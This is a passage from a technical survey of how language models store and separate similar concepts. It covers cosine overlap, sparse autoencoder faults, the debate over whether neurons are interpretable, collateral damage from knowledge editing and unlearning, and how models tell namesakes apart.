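A later layer could check for B by reading along B's direction, using the sum of products from the cosine formula. The reading averages 1 when B is active and 0.9 when A is active, because the two directions overlap. A threshold of 0.95 is only one standard deviation of noise from either average, so the test falsely detects B about 16 percent of the time when A is active and misses B about as often when B is active.

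Reading along the difference between the two directions separates A from B far better. The points for A and B are √(2 − 2 × 0.9) = 0.447 apart, or about nine standard deviations. A threshold halfway between them is about four and a half standard deviations from each point, so the error rate is roughly four in a million.

Nothing about the representation has changed between the two tests. The first reading picks up everything A and B have in common, and the second ignores it. How far this can go depends on the distance between the points relative to the noise:

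| Cosine | Distance | In standard deviations | Errors with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 20 | practically none |
| 0.9 | 0.447 | 8.9 | 4 in a million |
| 0.99 | 0.141 | 2.8 | 8 percent |
| 0.999 | 0.045 | 0.9 | 33 percent |

If the noise were four times as strong, the error rate would already be 13 percent at a cosine of 0.9. A cosine reported without a measure of the noise is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can tell two concepts apart.

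The difference reading cannot distinguish A and B both being active from neither being active, because it gives zero in both cases. A layer can avoid this by reading along B's direction minus 0.9 times A's. This new direction is at right angles to A's, so A no longer affects the reading, and a halfway threshold for B fails less than once in 100,000 times.

The toy model can't do this, because it reads each feature along the same direction it uses to store it. Real networks have separate weights for reading and writing. Shi and colleagues calculate how much this can reduce the error for d uncorrelated features of equal variance whose directions are spread as evenly as possible in m dimensions. The best linear readout divides the squared error by d/m, which is 10 for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions.

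But a layer reads along the useful direction only if training has adjusted its weights that way. The noise in a real network also includes interference from other features, some of which will be correlated with A or B. So the example shows that A and B can overlap strongly and still be separated almost perfectly, but it doesn't show that real models achieve this.

### How sparse autoencoders look for features

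All of this assumes that the feature directions are known. In a trained model nobody knows them in advance, and the sparse autoencoder is the most common tool for estimating them. It takes a hidden state h, turns it into a much longer list f, and rebuilds h from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first part of this loss rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity in f, so most of its entries are zero for any given token. Each entry is called a latent, and its direction is the corresponding column of W_dec. Researchers look at the texts that activate a latent and try to describe what those texts have in common. Ideally, each latent would correspond to one feature of the model.

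*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2025) tested whether latents separate the meanings of a word. It used 1,112 pairs of sentences that shared a word. The word had the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different meanings in the other half. For example, one pair with different meanings combined astronauts in outer "space" with the "space" between someone's teeth. The "space" between the teeth was also paired with an open "space" in the jungle, which counted as the same meaning.

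The researchers ran the sentences through GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and applied a sparse autoencoder with 32 latents for every dimension of the hidden state. For each sentence, they noted which latent was most active at the shared word. Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs in which both sentences had the same strongest latent, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs in which the strongest latents differed.

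Specificity was generally higher in deeper layers, even though the autoencoders reconstructed those layers less accurately. It was also higher for the output of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, than for the other parts of a layer. Both results make sense if the model works out the meaning of a word gradually from its context. Accuracy rose with the number of latents up to a point, then levelled off.

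Two newer kinds of autoencoder, TopK and JumpReLU, are designed to improve the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active latents, but both did worse than the plain ReLU version on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Among pairs with matching latents, precision is the share that have the same meaning.

A rise in specificity could partly reflect latents that respond to increasingly narrow contexts. An autoencoder whose strongest latent differed for every sentence would have a specificity of 100 percent and a recall of zero. The test also ignores every latent except the strongest. Two meanings of "space" might share a strongest latent for the word itself and differ in the second strongest, and the test would count this as a failure even though the latents distinguish the two meanings.

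### When the tool merges or splits what the model does not

Sparse autoencoders have three known faults that are relevant to conflation. To see how they arise, suppose a model has perpendicular directions for "musician" and "cellist", and every mention of a cellist activates both with a strength of 1.

An autoencoder with one latent for each direction would need both latents to represent a cellist, for a sparsity penalty of 2. A latent that points halfway between the two directions can represent a cellist by itself, which reduces the penalty to √2, or about 1.41, and still gives a perfect reconstruction. The "musician" latent then does not activate for cellists, even though they are musicians. This is called absorption because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one.

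Feature splitting occurs when an autoencoder has more latents than it needs. The autoencoder may use separate latents for cellists, pianists and singers instead of one for musicians, or even separate latents for the same person in concert reviews and in obituaries. A researcher who finds two latents for Marta Oldenkamp therefore can't conclude that the model represents two women with that name.

Hedging is the opposite problem and the one most easily mistaken for conflation. It occurs when the autoencoder has too few latents, so one latent mixes correlated features. Suppose the model represents "musician" and "cellist" as directions at right angles, half of the musicians mentioned are cellists, and the autoencoder has only one latent for both directions. The direction with the lowest squared error is then about 0.85 of "musician" plus 0.53 of "cellist". Its average squared error is 0.19,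 compared with 0.5 for a latent that represents only "musician". The two concepts therefore appear as one in the autoencoder even though they are separate in the model.

Sparse autoencoders are most likely to merge features that are correlated, as similar concepts usually are. Shi and colleagues cite Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that setting the number of active latents too low makes mixtures of correlated features more likely. Shi and colleagues also point out that correlated features sometimes do share a direction in the network, so a merged latent may be accurate. Training a probe on the hidden states can distinguish these cases. If the probe separates the two concepts, the autoencoder merged them. If even a nonlinear probe fails, the model itself has probably merged them.

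An autoencoder trained for reconstruction can also lose small differences between hidden states, because they add little to the reconstruction error. In the invented case of the two Marta Oldenkamps, the hidden states were (10, 1) and (10, −1). An autoencoder that kept only the first number would preserve 99 percent of the squared length but lose all of the difference between them.

Shi and colleagues describe an experiment showing that a small part of a concept's representation can have a large effect on a model's output. Researchers at Anthropic isolated a part of each concept's representation that they chose for its influence on the output, and that accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the representation's variance. When they swapped this part for the matching part of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent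 when they swapped the rest of the representation. The models were proprietary, and no one seems to have replicated the result.

Clear descriptions of latents aren't much reassurance either. In one comparison in the survey, a language model used written descriptions of latents to predict when they would be active. It scored 0.90 for a trained autoencoder and 0.87 for one whose directions stayed random. A probe seems better for testing whether a model separates two particular entities, since it targets only that distinction.

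### The dispute over single neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because the network's own neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. Each layer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number and adds that multiple of a fixed vector to the hidden state (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in a small language model that responds to citations, dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation, called superposition, is that a network with too few neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts.

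A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several features, even when those features don't overlap, so polysemantic neurons aren't proof of overlap. If two features are at right angles and each has its own neuron, rotating both features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both. The features are still at right angles, and no information is lost.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main examples. Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, had helped establish the older view. One neuron in an early image-recognition network responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both have, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another example, a car detector seemed to spread its signal across dog neurons, but Cammarata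 found nothing later in the network that uses the combination.

Cammarata attributes most apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that does one job comes to do related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Counting positive and negative activity separately, he estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

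If Cammarata is right, unrelated concepts seldom share a neuron, but similar ones often do. When he retrained the image network with less capacity, it used one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than for cars and something unrelated. With more capacity, it used several neurons for specific kinds of car instead. This pattern makes networks easier to interpret, but they could still conflate similar concepts. Two obscure cellists, for example, are the sort of concepts that would share a neuron, and that neuron would be counted as clean in the 90 percent figure.

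Cammarata acknowledges that the figure also depends on how much weak activity to include and on what counts as one job. In his account, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages. Other researchers were less convinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how top models work.

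A technical companion by Cammarata and others at Goodfire makes a more moderate claim. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single or dominant role, but that some are polysemantic. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is a much easier test than telling a passage about the Titanic from one about the Lusitania.

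The sparsity result may not carry over to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, compared with 7.8 percent in the Goodfire study. The largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so it has more activity to explain.

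*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons add to the hidden state as well as what activates them. It reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. This is evidence against the idea that a neuron's output is usually a mix of unrelated concepts. It is compatible with the older observation that a neuron responds to unrelated inputs, because the neuron may serve different purposes on different occasions.

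Neither result shows that superposition is absent from the hidden state. A layer typically has several times as many neurons as the hidden state has dimensions, so the vectors that the neurons add must overlap even if each neuron represents only one concept. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. A model could therefore distinguish two people through a combination of neurons, even if no single neuron distinguishes them.

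In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the Gospel writer John. This output is easy to interpret, but because it is the same in both cases, information about which John the text concerns has to come from the rest of the network.

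## What editing or erasing one fact does to its neighbours

The same neuron adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel writer, but that alone doesn't show how much depends on the sharing. Researchers can test this by changing what the model has learned about one thing and checking whether its answers about another change too. If a model stores its facts about two cellists separately, changing one cellist's city from Ghent to Antwerp should leave the other's as Bruges.

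If editing a fact about one cellist also changes the model's answers about a second cellist, the result is harder to interpret. Some side effects are correct. For example, an edit that transfers a footballer to a foreign club should also change the league he plays in, though not his nationality. The editing method may also have been imprecise, in which case the unwanted changes are weak evidence about how the model stores facts.

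### How editing and unlearning work

Knowledge editing replaces a fact in a trained model without retraining it. The most common editors change a table of weights W in one or more of the middle layers. At the subject's name, the network computes a list of numbers k, called the key, and the table turns it into a value, v = Wk, that later layers use to produce the answer. To get a new value v′, the editor adds an update Δ to the table. The smallest update that works is

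Δ = r kᵀ / |k|², where r = v′ − Wk

Other facts pass through the same table. If a neighbouring fact has a key q of the same length, its value shifts by

Δq = r cos(k, q)

An edit doesn't affect a neighbour at right angles to the edited fact, while a neighbour whose cosine with that fact is 0.9 receives 90 percent of the change. The editor ROME makes updates of this general form, and its successor MEMIT spreads many edits over several layers.

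Unlearning trains a model to lose chosen knowledge. Developers collect a forget set of texts to erase and usually a retain set of texts to protect. The simplest algorithm, gradient ascent, adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the forget set less probable. Many algorithms also continue ordinary training on the retain set.

### Predicting the damage from overlap

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, tested whether the overlap between two facts predicts how much editing one disturbs the other. They turned each fact into a prompt, such as "The capital of Denmark is", and took the hidden state h at the last token of the subject's name. They used the last of the layers that earlier research had linked to recalling facts, about a third of the way through the model. The entanglement score of two facts is the cosine similarity of their hidden states:

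E(i, j) = cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

Later words cannot affect this hidden state, so two prompts that differ only after the name score 1. Prompts about two entities with the same name would also score 1 if nothing before the name distinguished them.

The researchers assembled 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects. For each of three models, they sampled 1,000 pairs consisting of a fact to edit and a fact that should stay the same, then applied five editors. They measured the disturbance to the second fact by the shift in the model's scores for all possible next tokens and by the shift in the log-probability of the original answer. The table gives the range across editors of Spearman's rank correlation between entanglement and disturbance, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order:

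| Model | Shift in all scores | Shift in the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.85–0.92 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-J | 0.86–0.92 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.80–0.88 | 0.70–0.80 |

An older method that compares gradients reached correlations of only 0.31 to 0.69. The newer method's correlations are high, but Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of disturbances, which tends to produce higher correlations than a random sample would. Their layer-by-layer analysis of the same pairs also gives lower correlations for Llama 3 (0.62 to 0.71 for the shift in all scores), and they don't explain the difference.

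Disturbances were small for scores below about 0.7 and rose steeply above that. Baser and colleagues linked every pair of facts that scored above 0.7 and searched for densely connected clusters. One cluster in GPT-J contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 88 percent of its links joined facts about different subjects. The most connected facts in GPT-J were about entertainers. Kate Winslet's citizenship was linked to 1,257 other facts, and Audrey Hepburn's burial place to 1,233. In GPT2-XL and Llama 3, the most connected facts were mostly about countries, such as who leads the governments of Spain and Poland. The paper describes the linked facts as "affected", but the links are predictions from the score, not measured damage.

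A high score doesn't guarantee a disturbance. Changing Denmark's capital to London shifted the log-probability of "Stockholm" as Sweden's capital by only 0.07, despite a score of 0.88. Some of the other pairs that Baser and colleagues list as barely disturbed are less convincing examples. Editing the official language of the Italian Republic shifted the log-probability of "Dutch" for the Dutch Republic by 2.12, about a factor of eight if the logarithms are natural.

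These shifts also don't amount to conflation, since "Stockholm" can become less likely without "London" taking its place. *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes an edit that does cause conflation. The edit trains an image-and-text model to identify the man in a photograph of Joe Biden as Donald Trump. The edited model may then answer "Donald Trump" to a text-only question about Biden's full name, although the edit was meant to change only how the model identifies the man in the photograph.

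*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often editing one fact changed a model's answers about related facts. Averaged over five editing methods on GPT-J, about 65 percent of the neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. This happened more often when those facts' keys were close to the edited fact's key or to one another. About 63 percent of the facts that should have changed with the edit did so, and the rate was usually higher when their gradients pointed in a similar direction to the edited fact's gradient. Overlap between facts may therefore also help a model carry an edit through to its consequences.

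Unlearning produces a similar pattern. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) erased 100 sets of Wikipedia passages from two models with three algorithms. In all six combinations of model and algorithm, perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text, rose most for the erased passages, less for other passages on the same topic and least for other topics. With gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by factors of 5.2, 3.8 and 2.4. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points, so it fell only slightly more for the same topic than for other topics. *GONE* (2026) and *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measure distance inside the model instead of by topic, and also find more damage to retained facts closer to the erased ones.

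How entanglement affects the erased facts themselves depends on the algorithm. Shah, Hu and Le (2025, revised 2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, used a different entanglement score, based on how closely the people and things named in a question are connected to prominent ones in a network of co-mentions. They tested four models on Harry Potter and on US senators. Before unlearning, the score had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.51 with recall. After an algorithm that trains the model to give generic answers, the correlation was 0.16 to 0.33, so better-connected facts were still more likely to survive. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs, it was −0.14 to −0.25, so they were now less likely to survive.

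Two facts might have a high entanglement score partly because their prompts follow the same template, which makes all these correlations harder to interpret. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, found that similar sentence structure may matter more for unlearning than a shared domain or a relationship between the entities. In an example from *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025), erasing the answer to "When was Benedetto Varchi born?", about a Renaissance historian, can affect the answer to "When was Donald Trump born?".

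### Varying the entanglement itself

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, ruled out several of these alternative explanations. They kept the texts and the unlearning algorithms the same and varied how entangled the knowledge was in the model.

They trained six language models on English Wikipedia, each with 254 million parameters. The knowledge to erase was biology, which made up about 3.7 percent of the text. To control how far the models separated biology from everything else, they used selective gradient masking, a technique that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Data Filtering* for removing dangerous knowledge. It reserves a small part of each layer for biology, in this case 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons. Training then depends on the article:

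- Biology articles pass through the whole network, but only the reserved part learns from them.
- For a random 10 percent of the other articles, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
- The remaining articles train the whole network as usual.

Shilov and colleagues deleted the reserved part after training to remove the biology. Wybitul and colleagues left it in because they wanted only the separation. They trained six models, using masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the steps and ordinary training for the rest.

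To check that this worked, they averaged each model's final hidden states over each passage of text, which gave one point per passage. They then compared the points for biology with those for unrelated topics, using three standard measures of separation other than the cosine score. Separation increased with masking on all three measures, with the largest jump between 40 and 60 percent.

As a control, Wybitul and colleagues compared the unrelated topics with medicine, chemistry and earth science, the fields closest to biology. Masking treats both groups alike, so the distance between them should have stayed about the same. It grew, but only a quarter to a third as much as the distance between biology and the unrelated topics. They suspect that articles in the neighbouring fields contain biology that the labels missed.

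They then applied three unlearning algorithms, none of which used any information about how the models had been trained. Weighted gradient ascent reverses training on biology, giving more weight to tokens the model predicts confidently, and continues ordinary training on unrelated topics. Weight divergence regularization trains on unrelated topics while pushing the parameters away from their starting values. RMU pushes the hidden states for biology in random directions and holds those for unrelated topics in place.

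To compare the models fairly, Wybitul and colleagues looked at the point where each model's loss on biology had risen by 0.4. That corresponds to cutting the probability of the correct token by about a third on average. The table shows how much more damage the model without masking suffered than the most separated models:

| Algorithm | Damage to unrelated topics | Damage to fields near biology |
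|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times as much | about 4 times as much |
| Weight divergence regularization | about 1.3 times, with overlapping standard errors | more, with overlapping standard errors |
| RMU | about 4 times as much | no clear order |

This is better evidence of a causal link than the correlations, because the researchers set the degree of entanglement themselves. They trained all six models on the same articles and then applied unlearning to the same subset, so differences in topic, wording or frequency cannot explain why unlearning damaged some models more than others. With weighted gradient ascent, the damage also split the models into the same two groups as the separation measures did, one with 40 percent masking or less and the other with 60 percent or more. Earlier tests had mostly varied the data or the algorithm. For example, *Contrastive Representation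 Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reduces entanglement by adding a term to the unlearning algorithm, so any benefit could come from some other effect of that term.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking changes more than entanglement. It also concentrates biology in a few parameters, which might make biology easier to remove even if its hidden states were no more distinct. This matters less for whether a model stores two things separately, since entanglement and concentration both concern how the model stores its knowledge. The models also started with different losses, so the same rise of 0.4 may not represent the same amount of forgetting.

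A more serious limitation is that only one model was trained for each level of masking. The five repetitions covered the unlearning but not the original training, so chance differences between the models could have affected the results. The experiment also separated a whole field from the rest of Wikipedia, a much coarser distinction than the one between two cellists.

### Editing many similar facts at once

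Similar facts can also interfere with each other when an editing method changes them together. In *Orthogonal Representation Editing*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to edit Llama 3 8B in batches of 100 facts. MEMIT succeeded on 86 percent of edits to randomly chosen facts. When every fact had the form "The capital of [country] is [city]", it succeeded on 71 percent in French, 64 percent in Chinese and 56 percent in a batch that mixed the two languages. A second method, AlphaEdit, also did worse on the capitals.

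These rates measure whether the edits worked, not what happened to facts outside the batch. The random facts and the capitals are also hard to compare, because the random facts came from an existing dataset, while Gemini 3 wrote the set of capitals. Capitals may be harder to overwrite simply because training texts repeat them so often.

Yu and colleagues' editor removes from each edit the directions shared by sentences of the same form. In a test of 2,000 edits on a standard dataset, 94 percent of its edits succeeded, compared with 87 percent for MEMIT. But it was slightly worse at preserving unrelated facts, scoring 30 percent to MEMIT's 32.

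Some collisions come only from the editing method. In *MEMIT-Merge*, Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) found that MEMIT does badly when a batch contains several facts about one subject. It gives all of them the same key but requires a different value for each, and one key can't return several values. With five edits in a batch, the success rate fell to 46 percent. Computing one joint value for the subject kept it at 98 percent, without changing how the original model stored the facts.

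### Crude methods and shared storage

The main objection to using edits as a test of separateness is that all the damage might arise this way, from crude methods. The two Marta Oldenkamps show that it could. Let the glaciologist's key be (10, 1) and the cellist's (10, −1), as their hidden states were earlier. The simple update for the glaciologist, which reads along her own key, passes 98 percent of the change on to the cellist. An editor could instead use

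Δ = r (1, 10) / 20

Multiplying the row (1, 10) by the glaciologist's key gives 20, so she receives the whole change, while multiplying it by the cellist's key gives 0, so the cellist is unaffected. The model stores each woman the same way in both cases, but the damage to the cellist goes from nearly complete to none. AlphaEdit uses the same principle to protect a chosen set of keys.

Better methods also do much less damage. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) reports a test of erasing knowledge of hazardous biology in which a standard algorithm left a model with 44.6 percent of its original performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Adjusting the updates to stop them working against the retain set, the data used to preserve the model's other abilities, raised this to between 94 and 96 percent, while the model forgot a comparable amount of the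 hazardous biology.

Both the unlearning method and the way a model stores what it has learned can contribute to the same damage. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) compared each unlearned image classifier with one retrained from scratch without the erased images. Any damage beyond what retraining caused must come from the unlearning method. In a simple linear case, they proved that the extra error gradient ascent causes on a retained example is roughly proportional to the square of its overlap with the erased one, so an overlap of 0.9 causes about nine times the extra error of an overlap of 0.3.

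Dolgova and Stich trace the problem in another common method to the random labels it assigns to the erased images. These wrong labels also affect similar images, because they share representations with the erased ones. When Dolgova and Stich instead used labels from a small model trained on similar retained images, the results came much closer to those of retraining.

Careful methods have limits too. The update that spared the cellist is about five times as large as the simple one, and a larger update is more likely to disturb facts that the editor hasn't protected. In general, sparing one neighbour makes the smallest possible update larger by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between the two keys:

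| Cosine between the keys | Size relative to the simple update |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.98 | 5.0 |
| 0.999 | 22.4 |

Huang and colleagues derive the same limit by fixing the size of the update. The largest edit that leaves a neighbour untouched then shrinks as the cosine rises. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) proves a related result for a single step of unlearning. If the step has a maximum length and must achieve a certain amount of forgetting, then beyond some point every possible step harms the retain set.

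*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) derives a minimum for the damage that erasing one concept from an image generator does to others. For a given strength of erasure, this minimum rises with the overlap between the concepts. In one generator, the estimated overlap with other concepts was 0.65 for cats, 0.72 for castles and 0.92 for dogs. Erasing each of them left neighbouring concepts with survival scores of 90.9, 85.0 and 77.1 respectively. The scores fell as overlap rose, as predicted, but the comparison covers only three concepts.

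The experiment by Wybitul and colleagues is the best evidence that the method alone doesn't explain the damage, because the same algorithms did different amounts of damage to different models. The method does matter a great deal, since RMU harmed unrelated topics about a hundredth as much as weight divergence regularization did. But even RMU did about four times as much damage to the most entangled model as to the most separated ones.

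## How context separates two bearers of the same name

Before a model can use context to work out which Michael Jordan a text is about, it has to combine "Michael" and "Jordan" into one name.

### Combining the tokens of a name

Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that is no reason to think someone called Michael Duncan did. A network can't make this distinction by adding up evidence from separate tokens. Suppose each first name and each surname adds a fixed amount to a score for basketball, and the network answers "basketball" when the total passes a threshold. The mixed names Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan are made up of the same four tokens as the players' names, so their two totals add up to the same number as the players' two totals. If both players pass the threshold, at least one of the mixed names must pass it too.

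The network therefore needs a step that responds to the combination. A single neuron can do this:

ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1)

A neuron can output 1 when both "Michael" and "Jordan" are present and 0 otherwise, so it responds to Michael Jordan but not to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. But a network that gave every known person a separate neuron would soon run out of neurons.

Researchers at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia-2.8B, an open model, recalls the sports of about 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players. For athletes with two-token names, they narrowed the process down to a few early layers. Attention in the first two layers brings the first name to the position of the surname. The neurons in the next five layers turn the sum of the two tokens into a direction that represents the sport. A network reduced to these steps gave the right sport for 86 percent of a filtered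 set of athletes.

The researchers then tried to explain how those five layers work, and by their own account they mostly failed. They considered whether individual neurons each recognise some full names and supply all the model's information about those athletes. If so, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Michael Jordan. But among nine facts, only the year the NBA drafted him and the year of one of his Olympics relied on even moderately similar neurons. Blocking the connections between the five layers also reduced performance, so the layers must build on one another's results.

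The team also measured how much more strongly a neuron responds to a full name than its parts would predict:

excess = (Michael Jordan) − (Michael, other surname) − (other first name, Jordan) + (neither)

The excess is zero for a neuron that only adds up the tokens and positive for one that responds to their combination. The neurons that directly affect the sport typically produced only about 23 percent of the excess through their own nonlinearity, and earlier layers had already done most of the combining.

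Alternatively, the early layers might scramble each name into its own code, so that Michael Jordan and Michael Smith no longer look alike, and later layers might look the code up. Pure scrambling would treat known and unknown names the same way, but known names produced larger outputs. A probe could also detect the athlete's sport partway through the supposed scrambling, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. Some scrambling does seem to occur, since the outputs of most of these layers had lost 60 to 70 percent of their additive structure. A mixture of scrambling and lookup is still possible, and the researchers concede that it is very hard to refute.

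One neuron did have a fairly clear role. It responds more to baseball players than to other athletes, and fixing it at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responds to the word "External" in "External Links".

The evidence that early layers combine tokens is stronger than the evidence about how they do it. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that found neurons for "Libertarian", which the model received as "Libert" and "arian", and early layers that assemble "Beats Music" from its parts. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), researchers copied the output of one early attention layer from one text to another. This closed 51 percent of the gap between the later hidden states of two artificially split words, but only 6 percent of the gap for ordinary pairs such as "the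 cat" and "a cat". A personal name falls between these cases, because it consists of separate words but refers to one person.

The combining step also seems to work for unfamiliar names. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) report in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* that models can regenerate multi-token names from their hidden states, including names unseen during training.

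Combining the parts of a name doesn't separate two people who share it. "Michael" and "Jordan" form the same combination in an article about the computer scientist as in one about the basketball player, so a model could wrongly recall basketball when reading about the computer scientist.

### Separating the two Georgias

Sakata and colleagues measured how well context separates entities that share a name. They tested GPT-2, two sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B on a dataset that links each name in a text to the right entity. The dataset contained about 160,000 sentences and 7,900 entities. In it, 602 ambiguous names referred to 1,386 entities.

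For each entity, the researchers averaged the hidden states at all its mentions to find a centre. They then assigned every mention to the nearest centre, which gave one group per entity. Purity is the share of a group that belongs to its most common entity. Inverse purity is the share of an entity's mentions that land in its own group. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity)

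Suppose a dataset mentions Georgia 100 times, 80 times for the country and 20 times for the US state:

| Meaning | Nearest the country's centre | Nearest the state's centre | Inverse purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 76 | 4 | 0.95 |
| State | 5 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Purity of the group | 0.94 | 0.79 | |

The overall measures weight each entity or group by its size, so both are 0.91, as is F1. A quarter of the state's mentions are in the wrong group, but this barely lowers the overall score because the state is the rarer meaning.

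Sakata and colleagues plotted F1 against the ambiguity of the names and took the area under the curve, which is roughly an average across levels of ambiguity. In each model's best layer, this was between 0.8 and 0.9. For entities with several names, it was between 0.66 and 0.8, although the two ranges aren't directly comparable because the researchers grouped the data differently. Entities whose names had little in common were the hardest. Llama-2 7B had an F1 of only 0.5 on entities like Saski Baskonia, which is also known as Taugrés.

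In Llama-2 7B, the figure for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8. At layer 0, "Georgia" has the same list of numbers whether it means the country or the state, so the two meanings are mixed together. By layer 8, the two meanings form clearly separate groups. The figure for entities with several names rose from 0.3 to 0.81 over the same layers but was lower at layers 16 and 32. Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word may interfere with the representation of the current one.

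These scores are better evidence that the information is present than that the two Georgias naturally lie far apart. The researchers first reduced each hidden state to 20 numbers with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to find the directions that best separate the entities. Using so few numbers was reasonable, since even random vectors scored almost perfectly in high dimensions. But the researchers didn't apply this label-based step to the random vectors they used for comparison. Layer 0 isn't a complete control either, because no choice of directions can separate identical vectors. A probe had an F1 score of about 0.9 on mentions it hadn't been trained on, which is some reassurance, but it too used the reduced hidden states.

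The researchers also had the models read every sentence twice and took the hidden state from the second reading. A clue later in the sentence could then affect the hidden state at the name, which can't happen when a model reads a sentence once. The scores therefore probably overstate how well the models separate namesakes in ordinary reading.

Sakata and colleagues also left out entities with fewer than five mentions, so their results provide little evidence about people as obscure as the two cellists. The models they tested are old, and the largest has 13 billion parameters. No one seems to have repeated the measurement on a current model.

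In another experiment, the researchers tested whether a model can use the separation between hidden states. They inserted the hidden state at a name in place of an X in a multiple-choice question, such as whether X refers to San Diego or San Francisco. Llama-2 13B chose correctly about 74 percent of the time with hidden states from the best layer, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It did slightly better on entities whose hidden states were better separated, but the correlation was only 0.18. San Diego and San Francisco share only the word "San", so telling them apart is easier than telling the two Georgias apart.

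### Distinctions that look weaker in later layers

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) tested GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and the larger Qwen2.5-32B. They gave each model about 250 pairs of sentences that use a word in two senses, such as "mouse" for the animal and for the computer device. At every layer, they measured the cosine distance between the word's two hidden states and the difference between the next-word predictions those states would produce.

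In all three models, the cosine distance between the hidden states peaked in the middle layers and then partly fell, but the predictions differed most in the final layers. So cosine distance made the distinction look weaker in the layers where it affected the output most.

The researchers used activation patching to check that the late hidden states still mattered. They copied the word's hidden state at a chosen layer from one sentence into the other, then let the model continue. Copying it at a late layer still shifted the predictions towards those for the first sentence. This would be expected if later calculations can use a small difference between two similar hidden states, and it might also explain why the scores in Sakata and colleagues' study fell after layer 8.

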